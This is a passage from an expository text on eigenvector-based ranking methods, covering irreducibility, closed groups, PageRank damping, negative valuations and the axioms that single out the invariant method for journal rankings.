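| B | 0.276 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| C | 0.253 | 0.430 | 0.706 |

Its scores are 0.256, 0.212 and 0.531. Dividing them by 1, 1.174 and 3.219 and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the Liebowitz-Palmer scores, 0.426, 0.300 and 0.274. The row minima sum to 0.546, so each round multiplies the errors by at most 0.454. The long-run factor is 0.413, the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue, 5.26, to the largest.

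This rescaling is essentially the only one that works. In *Efficiency analysis for the Perron vector of a reciprocal matrix*, Furtado and Johnson (2024) prove the corresponding result for rows, that rescaling with the right eigenvector makes all the row sums equal and no other rescaling of the same kind does.

The left eigenvector also shows why no other eigenvector can be all positive. Saaty gives the argument in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process without the Theory of Oskar Perron*. Suppose that y is a positive list with πy = dy for some number d. Multiplying both sides by ℓ, entry by entry, and adding up gives λ Σᵢ ℓᵢyᵢ = d Σᵢ ℓᵢyᵢ. The sum is positive because every term is, so d must equal λ, and y is the eigenvector we already have. An eigenvector with any other eigenvalue must make Σᵢ ℓᵢyᵢ zero, so it must have entries of both signs. In the column-normalised example, the entries of (1,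 0, −1) sum to zero.

Software often returns all the eigenvectors in no particular order. The ranking is the one whose entries all have the same sign. If they are all negative, multiplying them by −1 makes them positive without changing the ranking they represent.

### Two peers, and what goes wrong with zeros

Suppose there are two peers, A and B. A gives a share α of its vote to B, B gives a share β of its vote to A, and each keeps the rest. Their scores a and b are stable when A loses as much as it gains, so αa = βb. If α and β are not both zero, the scores, scaled to sum to 1, are a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β). The second eigenvalue is 1 − α − β.

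| α | β | Scores (A, B) | Second eigenvalue | Repeated multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.1 | Converges |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | Converges |
| 0 | 0 | Any | 1 | Never moves |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | Alternates |

According to *Economic Networks* (2022), a matrix in this family is irreducible if and only if α and β are both above zero. It is primitive if and only if these conditions hold and at least one of α and β is below 1.

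In the third row of the table, each peer votes only for itself, so P is the identity matrix. Multiplying a list by P leaves it unchanged, so (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and every other list are solutions. No method of calculation can choose between them, because neither peer votes for the other and the valuations therefore contain no comparison of A with B.

In the last row, each peer votes only for the other, so multiplying by P swaps the two scores. The only solution is (0.5, 0.5), but if we start from (0.9, 0.1), repeated multiplication alternates between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) forever. We can still find the ranking by solving the equations directly or by averaging the old scores with the new ones in each round. Averaging replaces P by (I + P)/2, where I is the identity matrix. The solutions are the same because r = (r + Pr)/2 exactly when r = Pr.

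The second row shows that the ranking can be unique even when the matrix is reducible. A keeps its whole vote and B gives half of its vote away, so all the votes end up with A. B's score is therefore zero whether B is nearly as good as A or much worse. The next section covers repairs for matrices of this kind.

### Testing a matrix by following chains

We can test whether a matrix is irreducible by drawing an arrow from expert j to item i wherever the entry in row i and column j is not zero. We pick any item and follow the arrows from it, then from every item reached, until we find no new ones. Then we repeat the search from the same starting item, following the arrows backward. If both searches reach all the items, the matrix is irreducible, because any item can reach the first one and the first one can reach any other. Checking that every row and column has a nonzero entry isn't enough,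 because the identity matrix passes that check but is reducible when there is more than one item.

In Slutzki and Volij's tournament with four players, the arrows run from losers to winners: b and d to a, c and d to b, a to c, and c to d. Player a leads to c, which leads to b and d. Players b and d lead directly to a, and c leads to a through either of them. Every player can therefore reach every other, so the matrix is irreducible.

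The test also has an algebraic version. According to the 2024 survey *K-Primitivity*, an n×n nonnegative matrix A is irreducible exactly when (I + A)ⁿ⁻¹ has only positive entries. This works because an entry of Aᵏ is positive when a chain of k arrows links the two corresponding items. The expansion of (I + A)ⁿ⁻¹ contains every power of A up to n − 1, and no chain between two different items needs to be longer than that.

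This also completes the proof of the theorem for irreducible matrices. If P is irreducible and column-normalised, some power of (I + P)/2 is positive, and its columns still sum to 1. The argument with the row minima then shows that this power leaves exactly one list of scores r unchanged. The power also leaves Pr unchanged, so Pr = r, and no other list has this property.

Whether repeated multiplication by P itself converges depends on the loops, the chains that start and end at the same item. An irreducible matrix is primitive if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its loops. The swap matrix is not primitive because all its loops have even length. An item that values itself is a loop of length 1, so one nonzero diagonal entry is enough to make an irreducible matrix primitive. Slutzki and Volij's tournament is primitive because it has a loop of length 3, through a, c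 and b, and one of length 4, through a, c, d and b. Cipollina and colleagues note that if the greatest common divisor of the loop lengths is k, with k greater than 1, exactly k eigenvalues share the largest absolute value.

Biswas explains why the loop condition is sufficient. Loops through the same item can be joined end to end, so loops of lengths 2 and 3 give loops of every longer length. Once an item can return to itself in any sufficiently large number of steps, adding a chain from it to another item gives chains of every large length to the other item. So from some power onwards, all the entries are positive.

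In the three-page example from Google's patent, the links form a loop of length 2, from A to C and back, and a loop of length 3, from A through B and C back to A. The first power of P without zeros is P⁵, the latest possible for a 3×3 primitive matrix. For an n×n primitive matrix, the exponent of the first power without zeros is at most n² − 2n + 2. The columns of P⁵ are (0.5, 0.125, 0.375), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Their row minima sum to 0.625, so every five rounds reduce the errors to at most 0.375 of their previous size.

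A lemma in *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) gives the general rule that if L rounds together shrink the distance between any two lists to at most 1 − δ times what it was, the error after n rounds is at most (1 − δ)^⌊n/L⌋. The distance may not shrink within a block of L rounds. In the Google example, if we start once with all the weight on B and once with all of it on C, one round moves the weight to C and A respectively, and the two lists are as far apart as before. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) contains another matrix for which distances may not shrink in a single round, although its second eigenvalue is safely below 1.

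### What the conditions mean in a tournament

Keener shows that if the entries are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the matrix is irreducible unless we can divide the teams into two groups that never played each other, or into two groups where one won every game between them. An irreducible matrix therefore can't include a winless team, because that team's row would be all zeros. It can't include an undefeated team either, because that team alone would be a group that won every game against the rest. Keener became interested in rankings when a rival university won the national championship as the only undefeated team in the country. The theorem doesn't cover such a season if the entries record only wins and losses.

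Splitting each game's point by the smoothed score also makes the matrix irreducible, whatever the results, as long as the schedule connects all the teams. Both teams get part of the point from every game, so there are arrows in both directions between any two teams that played.

Irreducibility doesn't guarantee that repeated multiplication converges. Keener states that it does, but the swap matrix is a counterexample, and the same thing can happen in sport. If two chess clubs meet and every player faces only members of the other club, each loop alternates between the clubs and so has an even length. The scores are still unique if the matrix is irreducible, but repeated multiplication can alternate between two sets of scores. Adding the same positive number to every diagonal entry fixes this, because it makes the matrix primitive without changing its eigenvectors. A college football season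 doesn't have this problem, because under the smoothed score, three teams that all played one another are enough to create a loop of length 3.

### What uniqueness leaves open

The conditions of the theorem depend only on which entries are zero, so a matrix of random or mistaken positive numbers also has exactly one ranking. Suppose we confuse rows with columns in the original table of the three peers, so that the valuations each peer received count as the ones it gave. The invariant scores become 0.167 for A, 0.208 for B and 0.625 for C, which reverses the correct order. The calculation still runs without error, and the scores are positive and the only solution. This mistake is easy to make because publications differ in whether they put experts in rows or columns.

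The counting, Liebowitz-Palmer and invariant methods each give one well-defined answer for the same table, but the answers differ, so uniqueness does not settle which method to use. Keener ranked football teams from the 1989 season with four methods: the linear method, the nonlinear method, and two that estimate each team's probability of winning, one by least squares and the other by maximum likelihood. He used the Perron-Frobenius theorem or a related nonlinear theorem to show that each method has a unique solution. Oklahoma, with seven wins and four losses, came 57th, 29th, 44th and 29th, respectively. Keener concluded that "there is no unique way to devise a ranking scheme", and found that fixing one undesirable feature of a method invariably produced another odd result.

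The theorem also doesn't show that a ranking is fair. It applies to the three peers whether or not they may vote for themselves, but A wins in one case and B in the other, so allowing or forbidding such votes needs a separate justification.

A unique ranking can still be unstable. Suppose two peers keep almost all of their votes for themselves. If A gives 1% of its vote to B and B gives 2% to A, the scores are 0.667 and 0.333. If A gives 2% and B gives 1%, the scores are 0.333 and 0.667. Both matrices are positive and their entries differ by at most 0.01, but the order of the peers is reversed. The shrinking factor is 0.97 in both cases. A factor this close to 1 makes repeated multiplication converge slowly and allows small errors in the judgements to change the scores a lot. Vigna reports that Landau's 1915 paper included an example, from Landau's correspondence with Perron, in which small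 changes to the entries lead to paradoxical results.

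## What happens when valuations are zero or experts split into groups

Zeros in the valuation matrix can leave an expert with no vote to normalise, reduce the scores of most items to zero, or split the items into groups that no expert compares with each other. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers makes the ranking unique again, but those numbers may determine the ranking.

### An expert who values nothing

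A column of zeros cannot be normalised. Deleting C's only link, to A, from the three-page example in Google's patent creates such a column. A still splits its vote between B and C, and B still votes for C. *Evaluation of Authors and Journals* (Keller, 2008) leaves the column at zero, so every vote that reaches C disappears in the next round. If the pages start with 1/3 each, the total falls to 2/3 after one round, 1/6 after two and 0 after three. A shrinking total is the sign of this failure. Vigna gives the same matrix as an example whose only eigenvalue is 0.

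To repair the column, we have to decide where C's vote goes. Avrachenkov, Litvak and Pham, in *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor*, list three natural choices for a random reader who reaches a page without links. He can stay there, go back to the page he came from, or jump to any page at random. In the example, each choice gives a different ranking:

| What the reader does at C | A | B | C |
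|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes back | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Jumps to a random page | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.545 |

Brin and Page chose the random jump, which Sinn and Ziegler describe as replacing every entry of the zero column with 1/n. It is the only one of the three that keeps A's score above zero here. However, C gains by deleting its link, since its score rises above the 0.4 it had before.

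Dropping the item from the ranking can cause the same problem again. Removing C leaves page B with no links, and removing B then leaves A with none.

### A group that keeps its votes

A closed group is a set of items that all reach one another through chains of votes and give no votes to items outside the set. Suppose a fourth peer, Z, joins A, B and C and votes only for itself. A gives Z 1% of its vote and reduces its other votes in proportion, while B and C vote as before. The invariant scores are now 0 for A, B and C and 1 for Z.

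This follows from counting votes. Let s be the total score of a closed group, and let f be the score that flows into it from outside in each round. Nothing flows out, so the scores can only be stable if s = s + f, which means f = 0. Everyone outside who votes for the group must score zero, and so must everyone who votes for them, and so on. Keller proves this for a set of authors who cite a second set that never cites them back. He calls the result unsatisfactory and suggests treating such matrices differently.

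Stopping the calculation early can hide a closed group. Starting from 0.25 each, the scores of A, B, C and Z after 20 rounds are 0.340, 0.204, 0.137 and 0.320, which looks like a sensible ranking with Z second. But the combined score of A, B and C falls by about 0.5% every round, and after 1,000 rounds it is only 0.005. Scores that keep drifting in one direction, however slowly, are a reason to look for a closed group.

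The Liebowitz-Palmer method does not normalise valuations, so a group's scores depend on how large its valuations are as well as on who values whom. Suppose A gives itself 4 points and B 1 point, while B gives itself 2 points and A none. The invariant method gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, but the Liebowitz-Palmer method gives them 2/3 and 1/3. If B gives itself 5 points instead of 2, the Liebowitz-Palmer scores also become 0 and 1.

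### Two groups that ignore each other

With two closed groups and nobody outside them, the invariant equations have infinitely many solutions. Each group has its own unique scores, and any weighted average of the two lists also solves the equations. For example, the first group's scores can total 0.9 and the second's 0.1, or the reverse. Keller remarks that this could happen to authors in completely separate fields, and that it is not surprising if their scores are unrelated.

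Repeated multiplication still converges if each group's matrix is primitive, but each group keeps the total it started with, so the final scores depend on the starting list. Two runs will show this if their starting lists divide the total differently between the groups. The eigenvalues also show it, because 1 appears once for each closed group. Software that returns eigenvectors may give one group positive scores and the other negative ones, since the difference between two solutions is also an eigenvector.

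The Liebowitz-Palmer method usually has a unique answer here, but a strange one. Masuyama (2025) points out in *PureRank* that several closed groups don't by themselves prevent uniqueness when the columns are not normalised. If one matrix combines the three peers, whose Perron eigenvalue is 12.74, with the earlier pair, whose rows are (3, 2) and (1, 2) and whose eigenvalue is 4, the three peers get the whole score and the pair gets nothing. If the pair multiply all their valuations by 4, their eigenvalue becomes 16 and they get the whole score instead, even though neither group has valued the other.

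### How often matrices split

Web pages normally split into groups. Son, Christensen and colleagues (2012), in *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor*, studied a 2002 snapshot of the 281,903 pages in Stanford University's domain. The pages form 29,914 groups within which every page can reach every other by following links, and the largest group contains 53% of the pages. Robert Tarjan's algorithm finds all the groups in a single search through the links.

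Avrachenkov and colleagues crawled the 318,585-page site of the French research institute INRIA. Even after they let the reader jump at random from pages without links, 17,903 pages still had no path back to the main part of the site.

Citations between papers are a harder case, because a paper can normally cite only earlier papers, so chains of citations rarely lead back to where they started. Masuyama examined a citation network in high-energy physics in which only seven papers belong to closed groups. In a co-authorship network every link runs both ways, so no link leads out of any group.

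*Citation graph, weighted impact factors and performance indices* (2009) says that the matrix of citations between researchers could be reducible, but considers this unlikely because many citations cross between subfields. That is plausible for large journals or authors with long records, but less so for individual papers. A field that cites its neighbours only a few times is enough to cause the problem described next.

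### When the groups barely touch

The two peers from the previous section who keep almost all of their votes are an example of groups that are only weakly connected. If A gives B a share a of its vote and B gives A a share b, their scores are in the ratio b to a. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.002, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3, and swapping these two tiny shares reverses the ranking.

If journals A and B each give 1,000 references, and A cites B once while B cites A twice, those three references out of 2,000 determine the ranking. If A cites B four times instead of once, A's score falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

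The second eigenvalue is 0.997, so the error takes about 230 rounds to halve. After twenty rounds starting from equal scores, A's score is only 0.51. A second eigenvalue this close to 1 is the usual sign that the experts have nearly split into separate groups.

Serrano (2004), in *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence*, constructs a case in which the result looks wrong even to someone who accepts the method. Two journals publish equally many articles, and each cites itself and the other k times, where k is large. Each gets a score of 1/2. Then a third journal of the same size joins:

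| Item | Valued by 1 | Valued by 2 | Valued by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k − 1 | k | 1 |
| 2 | k | k | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2k − 1 |

The newcomer has exchanged one citation with journal 1 and otherwise cites only itself. Every row and column adds up to 2k, so equal scores solve the method's equation and each journal gets 1/3. Serrano imagines a lunatic editor who, with one exception, accepts only papers that cite his own journal, which then gets a high score under the invariant method.

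The score of 1/3 depends on that exception. The newcomer's score relative to journal 1 equals the number of citations it receives from journal 1 divided by the number it gives back:

| Newcomer's citations to journal 1 | Journal 1 | Journal 2 | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Serrano turns his objection into an axiom, "limited influence of boundary journals". The axiom covers a group of equal-sized journals that all spread their references almost evenly over the group. A new journal of the same size joins, and the shares of references that pass between it and the others are close to zero. The axiom requires that the new journal's score not be close to an equal share, which is 1/3 in the example. He considers this a very weak requirement because it rules out only one value.

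His impossibility theorem states that no ranking method satisfies both this axiom and the five that Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had proposed for journal rankings. The theorem follows because Palacios-Huerta and Volij had shown that only the invariant method satisfies their five axioms, and the example shows that this method violates the sixth.

Serrano's explanation is that the method need not be continuous at reducible matrices. In the example with two peers, if a and b shrink to zero while b stays twice as large as a, the scores stay at 2/3 and 1/3. If a stays twice as large as b instead, they stay at 1/3 and 2/3. Both paths end at the same matrix, in which each peer votes only for itself. Every list of scores is a solution there, but none is the limit of the scores along both paths. Making every entry positive would not prevent results like the newcomer's score in Serrano's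 table. The method is continuous at irreducible matrices, so replacing the table's zeros with tiny positive numbers would hardly change that score.

The score of 1/3 has some justification, because the only evidence comparing the newcomer with the others is one citation in each direction, which puts them level. But the score doesn't show whether it is based on two citations or thousands. Serrano's practical lesson is to choose the set of journals wisely, which here means leaving the newcomer out until it has exchanged more citations with the rest.

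### Ranking each group separately

If the groups don't compare one another, we can rank each group separately and publish several rankings. This is the most honest solution when nobody needs a single list. Otherwise, we need a rule for combining the rankings.

Masuyama's PureRank is such a rule. It scores each closed group with the invariant method and multiplies the scores by the group's share of all items. Items outside the closed groups lose some of their score to those groups in each round. PureRank first returns this lost score to the outside items in equal portions, which gives them stable positive scores. It then multiplies these scores by the outside items' share of all items, reduces them slightly to offset the returned score, and adds the score lost in one round to the items that receive it.

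Among the four peers, Z forms a closed group by itself, with a quarter of the items. PureRank gives 0.372 to A, 0.224 to B, 0.151 to C and 0.254 to Z. These scores are far more useful than 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the proportions among A, B and C are almost the same as before Z arrived.

However, PureRank doesn't remove the discontinuity. If Z gives A even a tiny share of its vote, all four peers form one group and PureRank is the same as the invariant method. Z scores 0.334 with a share of 1% and 0.834 with 0.1%, and its score approaches 1 as the share shrinks toward zero. At exactly zero, it drops to 0.254. Masuyama acknowledges that the scores may be sensitive to changes in the links that alter the grouping.

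### Damping

Damping repairs all the failures at once by making every entry positive. Each expert follows its own votes with a share d, the damping factor, and spreads the remaining 1 − d evenly over all n items:

rᵢ = d Σⱼ Pᵢⱼrⱼ + (1 − d)/n

This is the invariant equation for a matrix with entries dPᵢⱼ + (1 − d)/n. (Some publications use d for the uniform share, which is 1 − d here.) The random reader follows a reference with probability d and otherwise picks one of the n journals uniformly at random.

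Each row's smallest entry is at least (1 − d)/n, so the row minima add up to at least 1 − d. By the argument in the previous section, each round reduces the errors to at most d times their previous size. The table shows the effect of damping on the four peers and the number of rounds that guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the error.

| Damping factor | A | B | C | Z | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
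| 0.5 | 0.299 | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.253 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 0.339 | 0.223 | 0.168 | 0.269 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 0.249 | 0.151 | 0.103 | 0.497 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.874 | 6,905 |
| 1 (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

A low factor pulls all the scores towards 1/4, and a high one lets Z absorb them. A factor close to 1 changes the valuations least, but it doesn't give the truest ranking on real web graphs. *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* (Boldi, Santini and Vigna, 2005) shows that as the factor approaches 1 on these graphs, the closed groups take up the total score, and the scores of important pages in the core of the web fall to zero.

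Damping also makes an endorsement lose strength with every step along a chain. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) observes that an intermediary passes on all the importance it receives under the invariant method. With a damping factor of 0.85, it passes on only 85%.

### What damping decides between groups

Suppose the items consist of closed groups only, and one of them has m of the n items. Add up the damped equation over the members of that group, and let R be their total score. The group's votes all stay inside it and none arrive from elsewhere, so the first term adds up to dR. The second adds up to (1 − d)m/n. Therefore

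R = dR + (1 − d)m/n, which gives R = m/n.

Each group's total score equals its share of the items, regardless of the damping factor or the valuations. The experts' judgements therefore affect the order within each group but not the comparison between groups. If one field has 30 journals and another has 70, their totals are 0.3 and 0.7. If the first field then splits every journal in two, its total rises to 60/130, or about 0.46, even though its research has not changed.

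When outsiders vote for the group, the total is

R = m/n + d f/(1 − d)

where f is again the score that flows in per round. For Z with a factor of 0.85, this is 0.25 + 5.67 × 0.01 × 0.339 = 0.269. The multiplier is 1 at a factor of 0.5, 5.67 at 0.85 and 99 at 0.99, which is why Z gains so much towards the bottom of the table.

Damping reduces the problem with near-splits. With a = 0.001, b = 0.002 and a damping factor of 0.85, the two peers score 0.503 and 0.497 instead of 0.667 and 0.333. Swapping a and b still reverses the order, but the peers' scores are now almost equal. Damping doesn't answer Serrano's objection, though. Equal scores also solve the damped equation for his three journals, so the newcomer still gets 1/3 with any damping factor. Uniform damping pulls every nearly isolated item towards an equal share, which is the value his axiom forbids.

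We can replace the uniform vote of 1/n per item with any list v of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. A closed group that receives no outside votes then gets the total that v assigns to it. If we have separate evidence about how the groups compare, we can use it to choose v.

### Damping as a rank-one change

Vigna uses a theorem that Alfred Brauer published in 1952 to explain why damping makes the ranking unique. Damping adds a matrix with the list (1 − d)v in every column. This matrix is rank-one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single list. Brauer's theorem shows that adding this matrix changes only one eigenvalue.

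Multiplying P by d multiplies all its eigenvalues by d, so every eigenvalue of 1 becomes d. Adding the rank-one matrix then raises one of them back to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If P has two closed groups, it has two eigenvalues of 1. The damped matrix has 1 and d in their place, so only one list of scores is stable.

Substituting the damped equation into itself again and again gives the scores as a sum:

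r = (1 − d)(v + dPv + d²P²v + d³P³v + …)

Here Pv is the result of one undamped round that starts from v, P²v the result of two, and so on. The damped score is a weighted average of these results, with later rounds counting for less. Vigna points out that this is Katz's index, with the starting list that Charles Hubbell added in 1965. Instead of normalising the columns, we can divide the valuation matrix by its Perron eigenvalue, but the scores may then need rescaling because they can grow without limit as d approaches 1.

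As d approaches 1, the weights spread more evenly over the rounds, and the limit is the long-run average of the undamped rounds, even if those rounds alternate and never settle. With damping, the random reader repeatedly restarts from the list v. In the limit he never restarts, so v only determines where he begins. If there is one closed group, he ends up there wherever he began, so v doesn't matter. If there are several, v affects how the score is divided among them.

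Avrachenkov and colleagues give the exact division for a uniform v. Each closed group's limiting total is the fraction of all items in the group, plus the fraction outside every closed group multiplied by the probability that a reader who starts outside ends in that group. Suppose that of 20 items, 4 form one closed group, 6 form another, and 10 lie outside. If a reader who starts outside ends in the first group 70% of the time, the limiting totals are 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Unlike in the case without outsiders, the division between the groups depends on judgements, but these are the judgements of items whose own scores are zero.

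### How much the damping factor matters

Brin and Page recommended a damping factor of 0.85, and most users have kept it. Avrachenkov and colleagues describe it as a compromise between reflecting the links and computing quickly. They argue that it is too high and recommend about 1/2, so that the main part of the web gets a fair share of the score. At 0.85, the pages on the INRIA site from which a reader can't return received a total score 1.95 times their share of the pages. The figure was 3.44 in a second crawl, of French mathematics and computing sites. This gives people a reason to build groups of pages that link only to one another. The argument assumes that a group's fair share of the score equals its share of the pages.

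Bressan and Peserico (2010), in *Choose the damping, choose the ranking?*, prove that for any number k there are networks whose top k items appear in every possible order as the damping factor varies between 0.84999 and 0.85001. They also construct a network of about two million items in which raising the factor by 0.001 reverses the order of the top 1,000. These networks are artificial, and the order was relatively stable on the real data they tested, which covered 41 million pages of the Italian web and 700,000 papers from the citation database CiteSeer.

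Son and colleagues found that the ranking of the Stanford pages changed more. Raising the factor from 0.85 to 0.95 reversed the order of about 4% of all pairs, or 1.6 billion. Some pages in the top 50 fell to as much as three times their original rank, and the top three pages changed places around 0.55 and 0.75. The order was most stable near 0.65, though they don't know whether that holds for other networks.

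They also show that rankings can reverse without closed groups. In their example, ten pages can all reach one another but fall into two pockets of four and six. Page 5, in the larger pocket, sends half its vote to the smaller one. The only way back is through page 2, which sends a quarter of its vote to the larger pocket. Page 5 ranks first when the damping factor is below about 0.7. Without damping, page 0 in the smaller pocket scores 0.268 and page 5 only 0.067. A near-split this small is easy to miss in real data.

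Rankings of authors by their citations seem steadier. *Discovering author impact* (2010) compares damping factors from 0.15 to 0.85 and finds that the rankings from any two have a rank correlation of at least 0.95, with most of the disagreement in the middle of the ranking. It also cites an earlier study by Luca Pretto in which the lower part of the ranking varied dramatically. Individual items can move a lot even when the correlation over the whole list is high, so anyone who cares about a particular item should check how its rank changes with the damping factor.

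Trying a few damping factors can't rule out reversals at values in between. Bressan and Peserico therefore developed a condition that determines whether one item outranks another for every factor. The sum above gives a simple test of this kind, which computes the undamped rounds from v and keeps a running total for each item. If one item's total is never below another's, it ranks at least as high for every damping factor. In the example with four peers, A's total stays ahead of Z's for about 50 rounds and then falls behind. The test therefore can't guarantee that their order stays the same, and the table shows that it does reverse between 0.85 and 0.99.

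Masuyama notes that factors of 0.5 or 0.6 may suit some applications better, such as sports leagues. The safest practice is to report the ranking for several factors and to treat any items whose order changes between factors as unranked relative to each other.

### Negative valuations

Experts sometimes want to mark an item down. Serrano observes that a citation may present a paper as an inspiration or as an egregious mistake, and that both add equally to a citation count. If hostile citations are entered as negative numbers, the Perron-Frobenius theorem no longer applies, because it requires nonnegative entries. Column normalisation can also fail, since an expert who gives 2 and −2 has a column sum of zero.

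In Serrano's example, two journals cite themselves and each other equally often, but journal 1's citations of journal 2 are friendly and journal 2's citations of journal 1 are hostile. The signed matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Multiplying (1, 1) by this matrix repeatedly gives (0, 2), (−2, 2), (−4, 0) and (−4, −4), so the scores rotate and never settle. The eigenvalues and the entries of the eigenvectors are complex numbers. Vigna remarks that complex numbers are a bad basis for a ranking because they have no suitable order.

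The method may still work when a valuation is slightly negative. In the original table of the three peers, A gives C 1 point. If A gives C −1 instead, the largest eigenvalue is 10 and its eigenvector is (5, 3, 1), so the Liebowitz-Palmer scores are 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111. All three are positive, and C's is lower than before, as expected. If A gives C −3, the two largest eigenvalues are complex and there is no ranking.

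Some matrices with negative entries have all the guarantees that positive matrices have. Elhashash and Szyld (2008), in *On General Matrices Having the Perron-Frobenius Property*, discuss eventually positive matrices, whose powers all have only positive entries from some point on. According to *A Perron theorem for matrices with negative entries* (2015), a matrix is eventually positive if two consecutive powers have only positive entries. The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, −1), in which the second peer marks itself down, passes this test with its second and third powers, and its scores are 0.707 and 0.293. A matrix can fail the test and still give a positive ranking. The table in which A gives C −1 does so, failing because its left eigenvector has entries of both signs, and Elhashash and Szyld give a similar example.

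In other cases the leading eigenvector is real but its entries have different signs. Suppose A and B value themselves and each other at 1 and C at −1, while C values itself at 1 and the other two at −1. The leading eigenvector is (1, 1, −1). *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) describes how Phillip Bonacich and Paulette Lloyd used this pattern in 2004. In a network of two hostile camps, the signs show who belongs to which camp, and the sizes of the entries show status within it. But multiplying the eigenvector by −1 gives (−1, −1, 1), which is equally valid, so the calculation doesn't determine which camp is better.

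The survey also covers simpler workarounds. Some methods ignore negative links or set them to zero, which discards the disapproval. Others rank the positive and negative links as two separate networks, which loses the interaction between them, such as the difference between a respected expert's criticism and a discredited one's. Adding a constant to every valuation removes the minus signs but changes the ratios between valuations, on which the method depends.

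## Which properties single out the invariant method

Since uniqueness doesn't settle which ranking method to use, we can write down what a good method should do and find out which methods do it. If we instead kept the method whose ranking looks right, our opinion of the items would decide the method. Economists call such requirements axioms. Kenneth Arrow used them to study voting and John Nash to study bargaining. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2002) applied them to journals in *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence*, noting with some surprise that neither the people who proposed journal rankings nor those who used them had tried to justify them.

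### The axioms

Palacios-Huerta and Volij score the typical article in each journal using the number of citations Cᵢⱼ from journal j to journal i and the number of articles nᵢ in journal i. Under the invariant method, a typical article in journal i has the score uᵢ = rᵢ/nᵢ, where r = Pr. This is Pinski and Narin's influence per publication.

They state five axioms, all for irreducible matrices. Anonymity requires only that the scores not depend on the journals' names. The other four are more substantial:

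- Invariance to reference intensity. If journal j multiplies all its references by the same positive number, no score changes. In symbols, u(CΛ) = u(C) for every diagonal matrix Λ with positive diagonal entries, because multiplying by Λ on the right rescales the columns.
- Weak homogeneity. If there are only two journals, with equally many articles and references, their scores are in proportion to their citations of each other: uᵢ/uⱼ = Cᵢⱼ/Cⱼᵢ. The axiom itself allows a constant factor in front of the ratio, but swapping the journals' names inverts the factor, so anonymity makes it 1.
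- Weak consistency. Take three or more journals with equally many articles and references. If we remove journal k and pass on the votes it received, the ratios between the other scores stay the same. The new entries are C′ᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ + CₖⱼCᵢₖ / Σₜ≠ₖ Cₜₖ, so k's votes go to the others in proportion to k's own citations of them.
- Invariance to splitting of journals. If a journal splits into several smaller journals with identical citation patterns, the score per article stays the same for every journal.

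The first axiom is justified by the idea that an article awards a fixed amount of value to the work it cites. A longer reference list divides that value among more articles but doesn't increase it. Weak homogeneity follows the economists Stigler, Stigler and Friedland, who measured the influence of one journal on another by the ratio of their mutual citations. Consistency requires that a method for ranking a few journals can be extended to many.

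Palacios-Huerta and Volij's theorem is that the invariant method is the only one that satisfies all of these axioms.

### Why only one method is left

For two journals that have equally many articles and references, weak homogeneity fixes the ratio of their scores, which fixes the scores. With three such journals, consistency lets us remove any one and find the ratio of the other two's scores. Repeating this for each pair gives all the scores. We can reduce larger sets to pairs by removing one journal at a time.

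The remaining axioms extend this to unequal journals. If A, B and C publish 100, 40 and 50 articles, we split them into 10, 4 and 5 journals of ten articles each. If their reference lists differ in length, we scale all the columns to the same sum. The axioms leave no choice at any step, so at most one method can satisfy them.

We still have to check that the invariant method does. Consistency is the least obvious part. With the columns scaled to sum to 10, the three peers' table is:

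| Item | Valued by A | Valued by B | Valued by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |

C gave 2.5 points to A and 3 to B, so when C is removed, 5/11 of each point given to C goes to A and 6/11 to B. B gave 2 points to C, so A's points from B rise from 5 to 5 + 2 × 5/11 = 5.909. A gave 1 point to C, so B's points from A rise from 3 to 3 + 6/11 = 3.545. The ratio 5.909/3.545 is 5/3, which equals 0.5/0.3, the ratio of A's and B's invariant scores before C was removed.

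This works for any matrix because removing an item is the same as eliminating one unknown from the equations. The equation for k gives rₖ = Σⱼ≠ₖ Pₖⱼrⱼ / (1 − Pₖₖ), and substituting it into the equation for i gives

rᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₖ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢₖPₖⱼ / (1 − Pₖₖ)) rⱼ

The term in brackets is the entry of the reduced table, since 1 − Pₖₖ is the share of k's vote that goes to others. The reduced table describes the journey of the student who follows references at random, with the visits to k left out.

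Consistency rules out some plausible methods, such as giving every journal one vote and counting only the votes from other journals. For two journals, this method agrees with weak homogeneity. In the table above, A gets 7.5 points from other journals and B gets 6, a ratio of 1.25, but if we remove C, the same method gives a ratio of 1.667.

The next table shows which of the four axioms some other methods satisfy.

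| Method | Reference intensity | Weak homogeneity | Weak consistency | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liebowitz-Palmer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same score for every article | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One vote per journal, ignoring self-citations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invariant with uniform damping | Yes | No | No | No |

Damping fails the splitting axiom because it gives every journal an equal vote, regardless of size. This is why the field of 30 journals in the previous section could raise its total by splitting each one in two.

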